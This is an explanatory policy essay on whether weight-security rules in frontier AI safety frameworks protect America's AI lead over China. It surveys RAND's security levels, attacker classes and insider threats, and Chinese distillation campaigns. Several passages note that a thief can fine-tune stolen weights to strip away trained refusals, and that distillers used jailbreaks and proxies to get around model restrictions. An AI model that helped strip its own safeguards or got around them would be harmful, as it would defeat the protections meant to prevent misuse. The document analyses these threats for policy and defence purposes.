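# Model-weight security in frontier AI safety frameworks as a way to protect the American lead over China

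## Model weights, security levels and safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Companies began publishing these frameworks in 2023 because they were concerned that a powerful model could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Most frameworks also include rules to prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has the weights can run the model unmonitored.

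Some people also see these safety rules as a way to protect the American lead over China in building the most capable models, since anyone who stole a model's weights would immediately have what its developer spent years and a great deal of money to make. Epoch AI, a research institute that compares models across many benchmarks, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article from late 2026, takes those seven months as its baseline and adds about two, since American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before release.

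### Why a copy of the weights is worth stealing

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program for combining them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Training sets the weights. A computer runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. When training ends, the file containing the weights holds most of the value of the developer's spending on chips, data and engineers' time.

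Creating a model's weights costs far more than using them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those models are old by now, but what matters is the contrast with running costs, which RAND puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Besides the weights, a thief needs enough chips to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the numbers fit together. RAND's researchers think that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel on the know-how behind AI models, notes that whoever has a frontier model's weights can deploy it immediately, with no further research.

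Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on a drive anyone can buy. Sending the file takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, and a little over 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles these times.

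A security team can notice a transfer that runs for most of a day to an unfamiliar address, and if the developer caps the outgoing connection at one megabit a second, the transfer takes about 93 days. RAND's researchers count size as one reason why weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize and take with them. The same is true of algorithmic secrets, the methods used in training. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how well a cap works in practice. Some thought it extremely useful and unlikely to disturb legitimate work much, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

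A thief also gets a model with fewer safeguards than the one the public uses. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon, and they run filters and monitoring on their servers to catch misusers and close their accounts. The stolen file doesn't include the filters or monitoring. It does include the trained refusals, but the thief can train the model further until they fade. This further training, called fine-tuning, costs far less than building the model did. For this reason METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of frameworks by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warns that safeguards on use work only as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counted in 2024 at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most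 capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

Weight security matters for developers that keep their weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Anyone can download open weights, so there is no need to steal them, and RAND leaves open-weight models out of its analysis. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models as open weights, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so the worry is mostly about China stealing American weights.

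### Test, threshold, protection

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published an early one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. Four more joined later, and by December 2025 METR could compare twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

The core of a typical framework is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer describes in advance. OpenAI's framework has a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which a model reaches if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. The developer then tests each new model against its thresholds. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk, it ran trials of how much the model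 helped novices, checked how well the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. Such tests can easily underestimate a model's abilities, since it may do better with better prompting or tools, so seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

If the results place the model at or near the threshold, the developer must apply stronger protections. OpenAI requires robust safeguards before it releases a "High" model and suitable security controls while it is still developing one. Eight of the frameworks METR compared also included conditions under which the developer would stop developing a model because the protections were not ready.

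METR found safeguards on use in all twelve frameworks and security against weight theft in eleven, the exception being the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company. Companies differ considerably in how strict the security must be and whom it must protect against. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The developer decides how strong those measures are. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to cybersecurity adequate to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable.

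The frameworks require stronger security as models become more dangerous, measured by how much they help with weapons, cyberattacks or the automation of AI research. This matters for anyone who wants to use the frameworks as competition policy, because a model could be the best in the world at most commercial tasks, and so very valuable to a foreign rival, while staying below every threshold that calls for tighter security. Commercial value and danger probably go together in practice, though the thresholds don't guarantee it, because the abilities that make a model valuable, above all in programming, also make it useful for attacks and AI research.

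### RAND's five attackers and five levels

When a RAND team led by Sella Nevo wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, safety frameworks often named the kind of attacker a developer should be able to resist but gave no concrete plan for doing so. The team aimed to provide a common scale. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and reviewed published accounts of real break-ins.

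The team used this material to list 38 attack vectors, or ways in which someone might get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. Four groups are ordinary computer crime, such as running unauthorised code on a machine, abusing a real user's login, breaking the system that controls access, or finding a way around it. The other five are further from a company's usual defences. They are eavesdropping, physical entry to a building, tampering with suppliers, weaknesses peculiar to AI systems, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing an agent in a job. The vast majority of the 38 have already been used in the real world. Defending against one group does not protect against the others, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights through a bribed engineer.

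The team then defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has all the means of the classes below it. The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the target was an average technology company with everyday defences. If a vector scored above 1 for a class, a defender against that class had to address it, and the team assigned the matching countermeasure to the corresponding security level. Security level 3 (SL3), for example, is a set of measures that should hold against OC3. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything that SL1 to SL3 require.

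| Level | Attacker it should stop | Means behind one operation | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Login with more than one proof of identity; a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic or low-priority attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights, on servers only; mandatory outside security reviews |
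| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider's own access | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; a programme against insider threats |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on them |
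| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers of security |

RAND offers these bundles as benchmarks for a security team to adapt, not as a certificate. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about details of SL3 and about basic matters at SL4 and SL5.

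### When the thief is a state

SL1 and SL2 are basic measures that offer little protection against a government's intelligence service. SL3 is the first level to offer meaningful protection, mainly because it addresses insiders, people with authorised access who steal or help others to steal. A state does not need to defeat a company's software if it can recruit or threaten somebody who works there. SL2 contains no defence designed for that case, and RAND's team calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL3 the developer reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and watches for misuse.

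SL3 does not cover the rest of a state's attack methods. RAND rated eight of the 38 attack vectors as likely infeasible for the three lower classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the higher classes. A company could defend itself well against criminals and disgruntled staff without preparing for these eight. State attacks also cost less than the agencies' budgets suggest, because agencies develop tools once and use them on many targets. The public record understates these attacks, since many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

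SL4 is meant to withstand the routine operations of such agencies. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of this class a year, at up to $10 million apiece. Even the upper figure is a twentieth of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, so a state can afford to try again after a failure. If, for illustration, a developer's defences stopped 19 out of 20 such operations, a state making ten independent attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once.

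Whether SL4 would be enough against China depends on how much Beijing prioritizes stealing the weights. RAND reserves its highest class of attacker for the few operations that the most capable states prioritize most, and a government that regarded frontier AI as decisive for its economy and military might well include the theft of a leading model's weights among them. Only SL5 addresses that case, and RAND is more cautious about how well it would work. It says that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of them.

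RAND's team judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5. Several of the necessary tools did not exist, especially those for keeping a model's weights isolated while it answers customers over the internet, and the team expected that companies would need help from the national-security community. The experts disagreed widely about how much the upper levels would achieve. Their views ranged from the belief that the SL3 measures would already suffice against every attacker to the belief that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

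## The argument that securing weights keeps America ahead of China

If RAND's upper levels can keep a foreign intelligence service out, or at least delay it, safety frameworks could double as competition policy. Written out in full, the argument for that use has five premises:

1. Stolen weights would cost America much of its lead. (See *What China would gain from stolen weights, and the record of theft*.)
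2. China is able and willing to steal them. (See the same section.)
3. The frameworks' security rules cover that theft. (See *Which thieves the frameworks require developers to stop*.)
4. Developers carry out the rules. (See *How far developers have met their security requirements*.)
5. The rules cost America less of its lead than they save. (See *What strong security costs and how much time it could buy*.)

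The conclusion that the frameworks serve American competitiveness depends on all five premises. If China would gain little from the weights, or isn't trying to get them, securing them does little to protect the American lead. If the rules don't cover theft by states, or developers don't follow the rules, theft is still a serious matter, but the frameworks don't prevent it.

### Aschenbrenner's case for securing the labs

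Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling very capable AI systems, made this argument at length in *Situational Awareness*, a manuscript he released in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, defines AGI as AI that can do complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Aschenbrenner's security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, warns that America may invest trillions of dollars in AGI only for an adversary to match the investment by stealing one file.

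Aschenbrenner doesn't think that every theft would matter. In 2024 he wrote that "stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe doesn't do that much for the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He most fears the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. China could immediately use such a model to improve its own AI, however far behind it had been, and the American lead would vanish. So by his own account, the claim that stolen weights would end America's lead was mostly false when he wrote, and would become true only when models could automate research. Kannegieter objects that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI comes later, so does the theft that Aschenbrenner fears most, though China could benefit from lesser models in the meantime.

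Aschenbrenner still wants companies to start early, because protecting weights from a state requires new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take years to develop. A company that builds a model capable of AI research before its security is ready will have to either press on, in effect handing the model to China, or wait and perhaps lose the lead. He doubts that companies can do this alone. One security expert estimated that, even after an all-out private effort, China would probably still get the weights if they were its top priority. Bringing the risk below ten per cent would take something close to a government project, with data centres cut off from the internet and staff who hold security clearances and accept constant monitoring. Aschenbrenner took some comfort in his belief that Beijing had not yet grasped how much AGI would matter, so companies only had to improve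 their security faster than Chinese espionage intensified.

In the short run, he worries more about losing algorithmic secrets than weights. He estimates that better training methods make computing power go about three times further each year, which is about the same factor by which he thinks American export controls raise Chinese companies' computing costs. He expects the secrets to be worth ten to a hundred times more computing power over the years leading up to AGI. He says that failing to protect them is probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. A framework whose security rules cover only weights would not protect these secrets.

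Aschenbrenner also answers the objection that strict security would slow American companies down too much. A company that alone accepts a 10 per cent slowdown loses ground to its American competitors, so none wants to go first. He argues that the country still gains if they all accept it, because progress at 90 per cent of full speed that stays in America is a bigger advantage than progress at full speed that China copies at once.

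That comparison treats theft as certain without the extra security and impossible with it. A better test is whether *c* < Δ*p* × *g*, where *c* is the lead lost each year because security slows research, *g* is the lead that a theft would wipe out, and Δ*p* is the amount by which security reduces the yearly chance of a theft. With a ten per cent slowdown, *c* is 1.2 months. If a theft would wipe out a lead of seven months, the average that Epoch AI measured, then security has to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 7) to save more lead than it loses. That is easy to believe for someone who thinks China is likely to succeed soon, but not for someone who doubts that China is trying or that any defence would stop it. The ten per cent is only Aschenbrenner's example, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that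 security able to stop states would slow research "a lot".

### Later versions, and the letters from Congress

In the first half of 2025 the national-security site The Cipher Brief published an opinion piece, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, about models that companies have built but not released. It puts China seven to ten months behind and argues that America can keep or widen the gap only if it guards these models. Beijing could use a stolen one to strengthen its military and its hackers, or to help train the next generation of Chinese models. Even if China lacks the chips to run a large American model for many users, the piece argues, a Chinese company could distil the stolen model into smaller ones that need less computing power and sell them more cheaply. Like Aschenbrenner, the piece argues that companies need the government's help.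 It wants the government to find out what internal models exist, share intelligence about attackers and put one agency in charge of helping developers.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold published *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* in the online magazine War on the Rocks in August 2025. Arnold (2025) fears that China will reach AGI first, through its own work or through espionage, and gain military and economic superiority. He cites the FBI's warnings about Chinese theft and a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that describes weaknesses at American developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure but points out that it doesn't prevent espionage.

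He proposes three tiers instead. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to test them and, under state supervision, keep the weights secret. For high-risk models the government would audit data centres, vet staff and classify both the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. Arnold would have the government share the cost, and he calls this "strategic co-investment" to win over people who see security spending as a regulatory burden. With a large enough subsidy, strong security would take less money from research, but it would still slow researchers down.

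Representative Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, made this argument in a letter on 30 September 2026 to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for details of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper, 2026), a Reuters report, says Khanna wrote that the theft of an advanced model by a hostile non-state actor could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could erase the American lead at a click. He added that a country's security and economic prospects had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies.

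The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and they don't appear to have published any answers since. The closest thing to a reply came in December, after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still vulnerable to state hackers. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of that report, gives both companies' responses. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and said it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. Anthropic conceded that it needed to invest more against advanced state attackers, and described protecting the strongest models as a matter of national security on which companies and government must cooperate.

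Republicans had asked similar questions in April, when Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine companies. The senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models (Senator Banks's office, 2026). They also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many of them have access to the weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026).

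All these advocates believe that China would gain a great deal from stealing model weights and would try to do so. None of them claims that the frameworks prevent this. Aschenbrenner cited Google DeepMind's framework of the time as an admission that the company had only the most basic protections. Khanna told Reuters that nobody can trust Silicon Valley's billionaires to write the rules that keep the public safe. The advocates' arguments support strong security, but a case for the frameworks would also have to show that their rules cover Chinese agencies and that developers obey them.

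Protecting weights also blocks only one way for Chinese companies to catch up. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, whereas few cases of stolen weights are known. Anyone who can send a model enough questions and collect the answers can distil it, so a developer could keep its weights safe and still lose ground. Representative Bill Huizenga has proposed a separate remedy, a bill that could lead to sanctions on Chinese entities that copy American models through improper queries, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* (2026).

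### Preventing a catastrophe and protecting the lead

Khanna's warnings about humanity and about the American lead concern different harms. To prevent a catastrophe, a lab must keep a dangerous model from anyone who would cause mass harm with it, deliberately or carelessly, whereas protecting the lead means keeping a valuable model from China. The same security measures can serve both goals when the model is both dangerous and the world's best, and the thief works for Chinese intelligence, which is the situation most advocates have in mind.

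Preventing a catastrophe and preserving the American lead require different assessments of a model and different periods of protection. A developer has to know what the model can do to judge whether a theft could lead to a catastrophe, but also has to know what Chinese models can do to judge whether it would shrink the lead. Once China has an equally good model, stealing the American one no longer affects the lead, but a model that can help make a biological weapon remains dangerous until there is a good defence against the weapon.

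Aschenbrenner sees protecting the American lead as a way of preventing a catastrophe. He thinks that a lead of one or two years would give American developers time to make very powerful systems safe, whereas a lead of a month or two would force them to race China and take enormous risks. But a longer lead helps only if the leader spends the time on safety, which a company under commercial pressure may not do.

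*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that Aschenbrenner's story of a decisive national contest helps to create the dangerous world he describes. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to human survival because they put national security ahead of the security of humanity. This objection is stronger against calls for a crash programme to build superintelligence than against securing weights, since protecting them threatens nobody. Still, American officials who keep saying that AGI will decide the balance of power give Beijing a reason to try harder to steal the weights.

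### Four cases

A model could lead the world in legal and financial work but stay below every danger threshold in its developer's framework. Ordinary commercial security would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but protecting the lead would require defences against Chinese agencies, which start at SL4 on RAND's scale. The framework wouldn't require those defences. Arnold's tiers have the same gap. They use thresholds for traits such as autonomous decision-making and dual-use potential to determine how closely the government guards a model, so they might leave a commercially valuable one unregulated, even though Arnold wants to stop China from overtaking America. The gap is smaller in frameworks with a threshold for automating AI research, since that covers the model whose theft Aschenbrenner fears most.

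If an older model could help a novice make a pathogen but several Chinese models outperformed it overall, its theft would not shorten the American lead. Only the danger would justify guarding it, and the developer would have to guard it against terrorists and criminals as much as against states. The same would be true of any leading model that Chinese companies caught up with. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reposted by ChinaTechNews. If an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability as a private one, a terrorist can download the open-weight model, so securing the private one prevents very little. Strong security still makes sense for dangerous abilities that no open-weight model has.

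Not every theft of model weights would shrink America's lead over China. If an engineer took a model's weights from one American company to another, the victim would lose money, but America's lead would stay the same, or might even grow if the recipient's models improved. Theft by an ally would also leave the lead roughly unchanged, unless the ally's security was so weak that China could steal the copy. Preserving the lead is therefore little reason to make developers defend against these thieves, but preventing a catastrophe is a good one, because each extra copy is outside the original developer's monitoring and gives terrorists and hostile states another place to attack.

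Washington's treatment of foreign users in 2026 seems to have been motivated by the danger of the models rather than by the American lead, although it concerned authorised access and not theft. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models with strong cyber abilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* (2026). Zimmermann's *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Better safeguards would not have been a good reason to lift the controls if the aim had been to deny foreigners a valuable model, unless the safeguards were meant to hinder distillation. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers.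 According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. Protecting the American lead is unlikely to have been the reason, since Britain is not about to overtake America in AI.

Finally, when a developer is considering publishing a model's weights, the only decision that matters is whether to publish them. To prevent a catastrophe, the developer must test the model first and withhold it if it is dangerous. Amodei wants the law to require safety tests before release for both open and closed models, arguing that open models are hard to monitor or fit with guardrails.

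Protecting the lead is a reason both to withhold weights and to publish them. Publishing the best American model would give it to China for free, but if American companies publish nothing good, developers around the world will build on Chinese models. American technology companies made the second point in July 2026 when they urged Washington not to restrict open weights (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommends building an American alternative to China's open models. The companies and the committee are concerned with who supplies the world's AI, which is separate from how many months ahead the best American model is. An American company could stay months ahead with a private model and still lose most of the world's developers to a weaker Chinese model that they can download.

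*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the conservative Manhattan Institute, tries to satisfy both aims. It would give companies legal protection to cooperate against theft and distillation if they promised to publish capable models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The published models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough for anyone to have, without threatening the companies' intellectual property. The institute concedes that the range of models meeting all these conditions is narrow.

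## What China would gain from stolen weights, and the record of theft

No government or company has publicly shown that China stole the weights of a leading American model. Estimates of how much such a theft would shrink the American lead therefore depend on what a thief could do with the weights. The evidence that China would try comes mostly from thefts of other things.

### What a thief could do with the weights

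A thief could run a stolen model almost at once, at least on a small scale. Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one server with eight H200s can hold a one-terabyte model. A few such servers would be enough for a team of military hackers or weapons engineers. Serving millions of customers takes many thousands of chips, and American export controls make good chips scarce and expensive for Chinese companies. A stolen model would therefore probably help China's intelligence services before it helped Chinese companies win customers.

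A thief could also fine-tune the model, which would wear away its refusals and could teach it new skills from private data, such as a hacking unit's records of past break-ins. The model could also produce training material for smaller models. Chinese companies already get such material by sending questions to American models, but a company that holds the weights can ask as many questions as its chips allow, and the developer can't cut off its access. It also learns more from each answer, because it sees the probability the model gives to every possible next token, while developers show their customers a few of these probabilities at most.

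The weights reveal much less about how to build the next model. A thief could study the architecture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, who studied algorithmic secrets, note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. But an engineer can't tell from the weights which texts the developer collected and which it threw out, or which experiments failed. Without that knowledge, a thief would have a very good model but couldn't make its successor, which the victim may already be training.

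A stolen model would reduce the American lead most if it sped up the thief's own research by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Chinese companies already use their own models for some of this work. MiniMax, for example, claims its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. The gain from theft would therefore be limited by how much better the stolen model is than the best Chinese model, and by how many copies the thief has chips to run.

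### A theft when America leads by six months

Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, slightly less than the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured and that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited in his testimony to the House select committee on China. Suppose also that both countries improve their models at the same pace, and that China steals the best American model on 1 January, the day its developer finishes it. The lead then falls from six months to zero.

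American developers keep working, so their best model is three months ahead of the stolen copy by 1 April and six months ahead by 1 July. Chinese developers have also continued their own research, and on 1 July they finish a model as good as the stolen one. The copy no longer gives China anything it couldn't make itself, and the lead is back to six months. Between January and July the lead averaged three months.

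China could keep the lead short by stealing repeatedly. If the lead is *L* months and China steals the newest model every *T* months, the average lead is *T*/2 when *T* is shorter than *L*, and *L* − *L*²/(2*T*) when *T* is longer. With a lead of six months, one theft a year would reduce the average to 4.5 months, and a theft every three months would reduce it to 1.5.

A stolen model that speeds up research could also shorten the lead permanently. Suppose anyone who has the model can do AI research twice as fast. Chinese researchers would then need three months instead of six to build an equivalent of their own. American researchers would also be working twice as fast, so from April onwards China's own models would follow the American ones by three months. Without the theft, China would have stayed six months behind, because it would have reached the faster pace six months after America.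 If the model makes research *s* times as fast, a single theft cuts the lead from *L* to *L*/*s*. At ten times the speed, a six-month lead shrinks to about 18 days, which is close to the theft that Aschenbrenner fears most.

| Case | Lead just after the theft (months) | Lead a year later (months) | Average over the year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One theft | 0 | 6 | 4.5 |
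| A theft every three months | 0 | 3, just before the next theft | 1.5 |
| One theft of a model that doubles the pace of research | 0 | 3 | 2.6 |

The cost-benefit test in the previous section assumed that a theft erases the whole lead. If the stolen model does little for research, the whole lead is lost only on the first day. The loss averages 1.5 months over the year, so the test overstates the value of security against a single theft of such a model.

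The loss could be smaller still. If China stole a model that was already three months old, the lead would fall only to three months and would recover in another three months. Chinese researchers would also get less of the speed-up than the Americans because they have few chips.

On the other hand, a thief can take a model that its developer hasn't released. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, so China could end up with a better model than most American companies can use. Some of the gains would also outlast the stolen model's advantage, because hackers could use it to break into networks and stay there long after a newer model had overtaken it.

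### Stealing the methods

A thief who wants to build the next model would do better to steal algorithmic secrets than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these secrets "algorithmic insights". They include new architectures, ways of cleaning training data, and techniques for improving a model after its main training or running it more efficiently. The same paper cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which agrees with Aschenbrenner's estimate of a threefold gain each year. Developers have also increased the computing power they use for training about fivefold a year, so effective computing power has grown about fifteenfold a year.

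Stolen methods are worth more than a stolen model to a country that can use them, because they apply to every model it trains afterwards. The RAND team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. A rival that stole this technique before its publication would have had no new model to run, but could have made each of its later models much more useful. The advantage lasts only until the rival would have found the technique on its own. The team says some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others might give one for years.

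A thief also needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method, though one who lacks them could sell it to a better-equipped buyer. China has all three, but fewer chips than its companies want, and a more efficient method partly makes up for the shortage. The RAND team cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 and R1 models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks, although it reportedly trained them with a tenth of the computing power or less. DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The team credits the success partly to better algorithms, including distillation. If Chinese researchers can invent such methods themselves, a stolen American secret loses its value sooner.

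The RAND team consulted 20 experts in AI research and security around a workshop in May 2025 to find out how methods leak. It listed 44 attack vectors, most of which also apply to weights. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation, and learning them from former employees. The experts judged several kinds of attack feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and exploiting badly configured systems. They worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip at a conference or a party.

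RAND's scale for weights calls for keeping them only on servers from SL2 upwards, which removes laptops as targets. No company can confine a training method this way, because it exists in code, documents, slides, chat messages and the memories of the people who use it. Methods are also much smaller than weights, so a cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for months would let a two-page description of a method through in a fraction of a second. The most valuable secrets are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The attention mechanism, the central idea of the architecture behind today's language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

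The RAND team's main remedy is to divide the secrets among small groups, so that no employee knows them all. OpenAI seems to have done the opposite for years. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that anyone with access to the company's code could also see the technical details of many of its projects. Dividing knowledge is hard on researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The strictest version the team describes includes on-site living quarters and limits on travel.

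Weight security protects methods to some extent. Defences against hackers and disloyal staff cover much of a company's other property, and a thief who can't get the weights can't study them for clues to the methods. The RAND team treats weight security as the base for further protection of methods. But it accepts that a company might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods, which would protect its current model well but leave the knowledge behind its next one poorly defended.

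### Learning from the answers

A company can distill an American model without a break-in. It buys access through an API, which lets its software send questions to the model, and trains its own model on the answers.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Defense One (2026) reports that the accounts produced 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 each, so individual accounts may not have looked unusual. The same month, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from several American developers.

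The White House took up the accusation on 23 April in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote that foreign entities, "principally based in China", were engaged in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models (quoted by CNAS). On X he added that they used tens of thousands of proxies, which hide where requests come from, and jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he warned that the distilled models can appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios named no companies. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

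In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a joint advisory that named Chinese companies they accuse of distilling American AI models. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) dates the advisory to 8 September and lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI among those accused. The agencies allege that the campaigns began in late 2024, and they specify which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the abilities sought as reasoning, coding and carrying out tasks independently.

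According to CyberScoop, the agencies also inferred from the scale of the distillation that it is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Scale is weak evidence of that, since six competing companies could each decide to copy the best models because it is cheap, without instruction from Beijing. The accusations are still good evidence that leading Chinese developers are willing to break American companies' rules to gain their models' abilities, especially since the agencies' account matches what Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported.

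Weight security can't stop distillation, because distillation uses the answers a model gives to customers and the weights never leave the developer's servers. Developers can check who their customers are and look for suspicious patterns of questions, but these defences are separate from weight security and imperfect. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee investigation that found Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American developers had tightened their controls.

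The committee has since backed a bill offering the kind of legal remedy Huizenga proposed. The bill would authorise sanctions and require the government to assess such attacks and publish a list of those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

Stealing the weights would still give China more than distillation does. Kratsios said that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer uses only in-house, so weight security is most valuable for unreleased models.

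The average lag of seven months already reflects whatever Chinese companies have learned through distillation. If American developers stopped distillation, their lead would probably grow, and China would then gain more from stealing weights.

### Known thefts and break-ins

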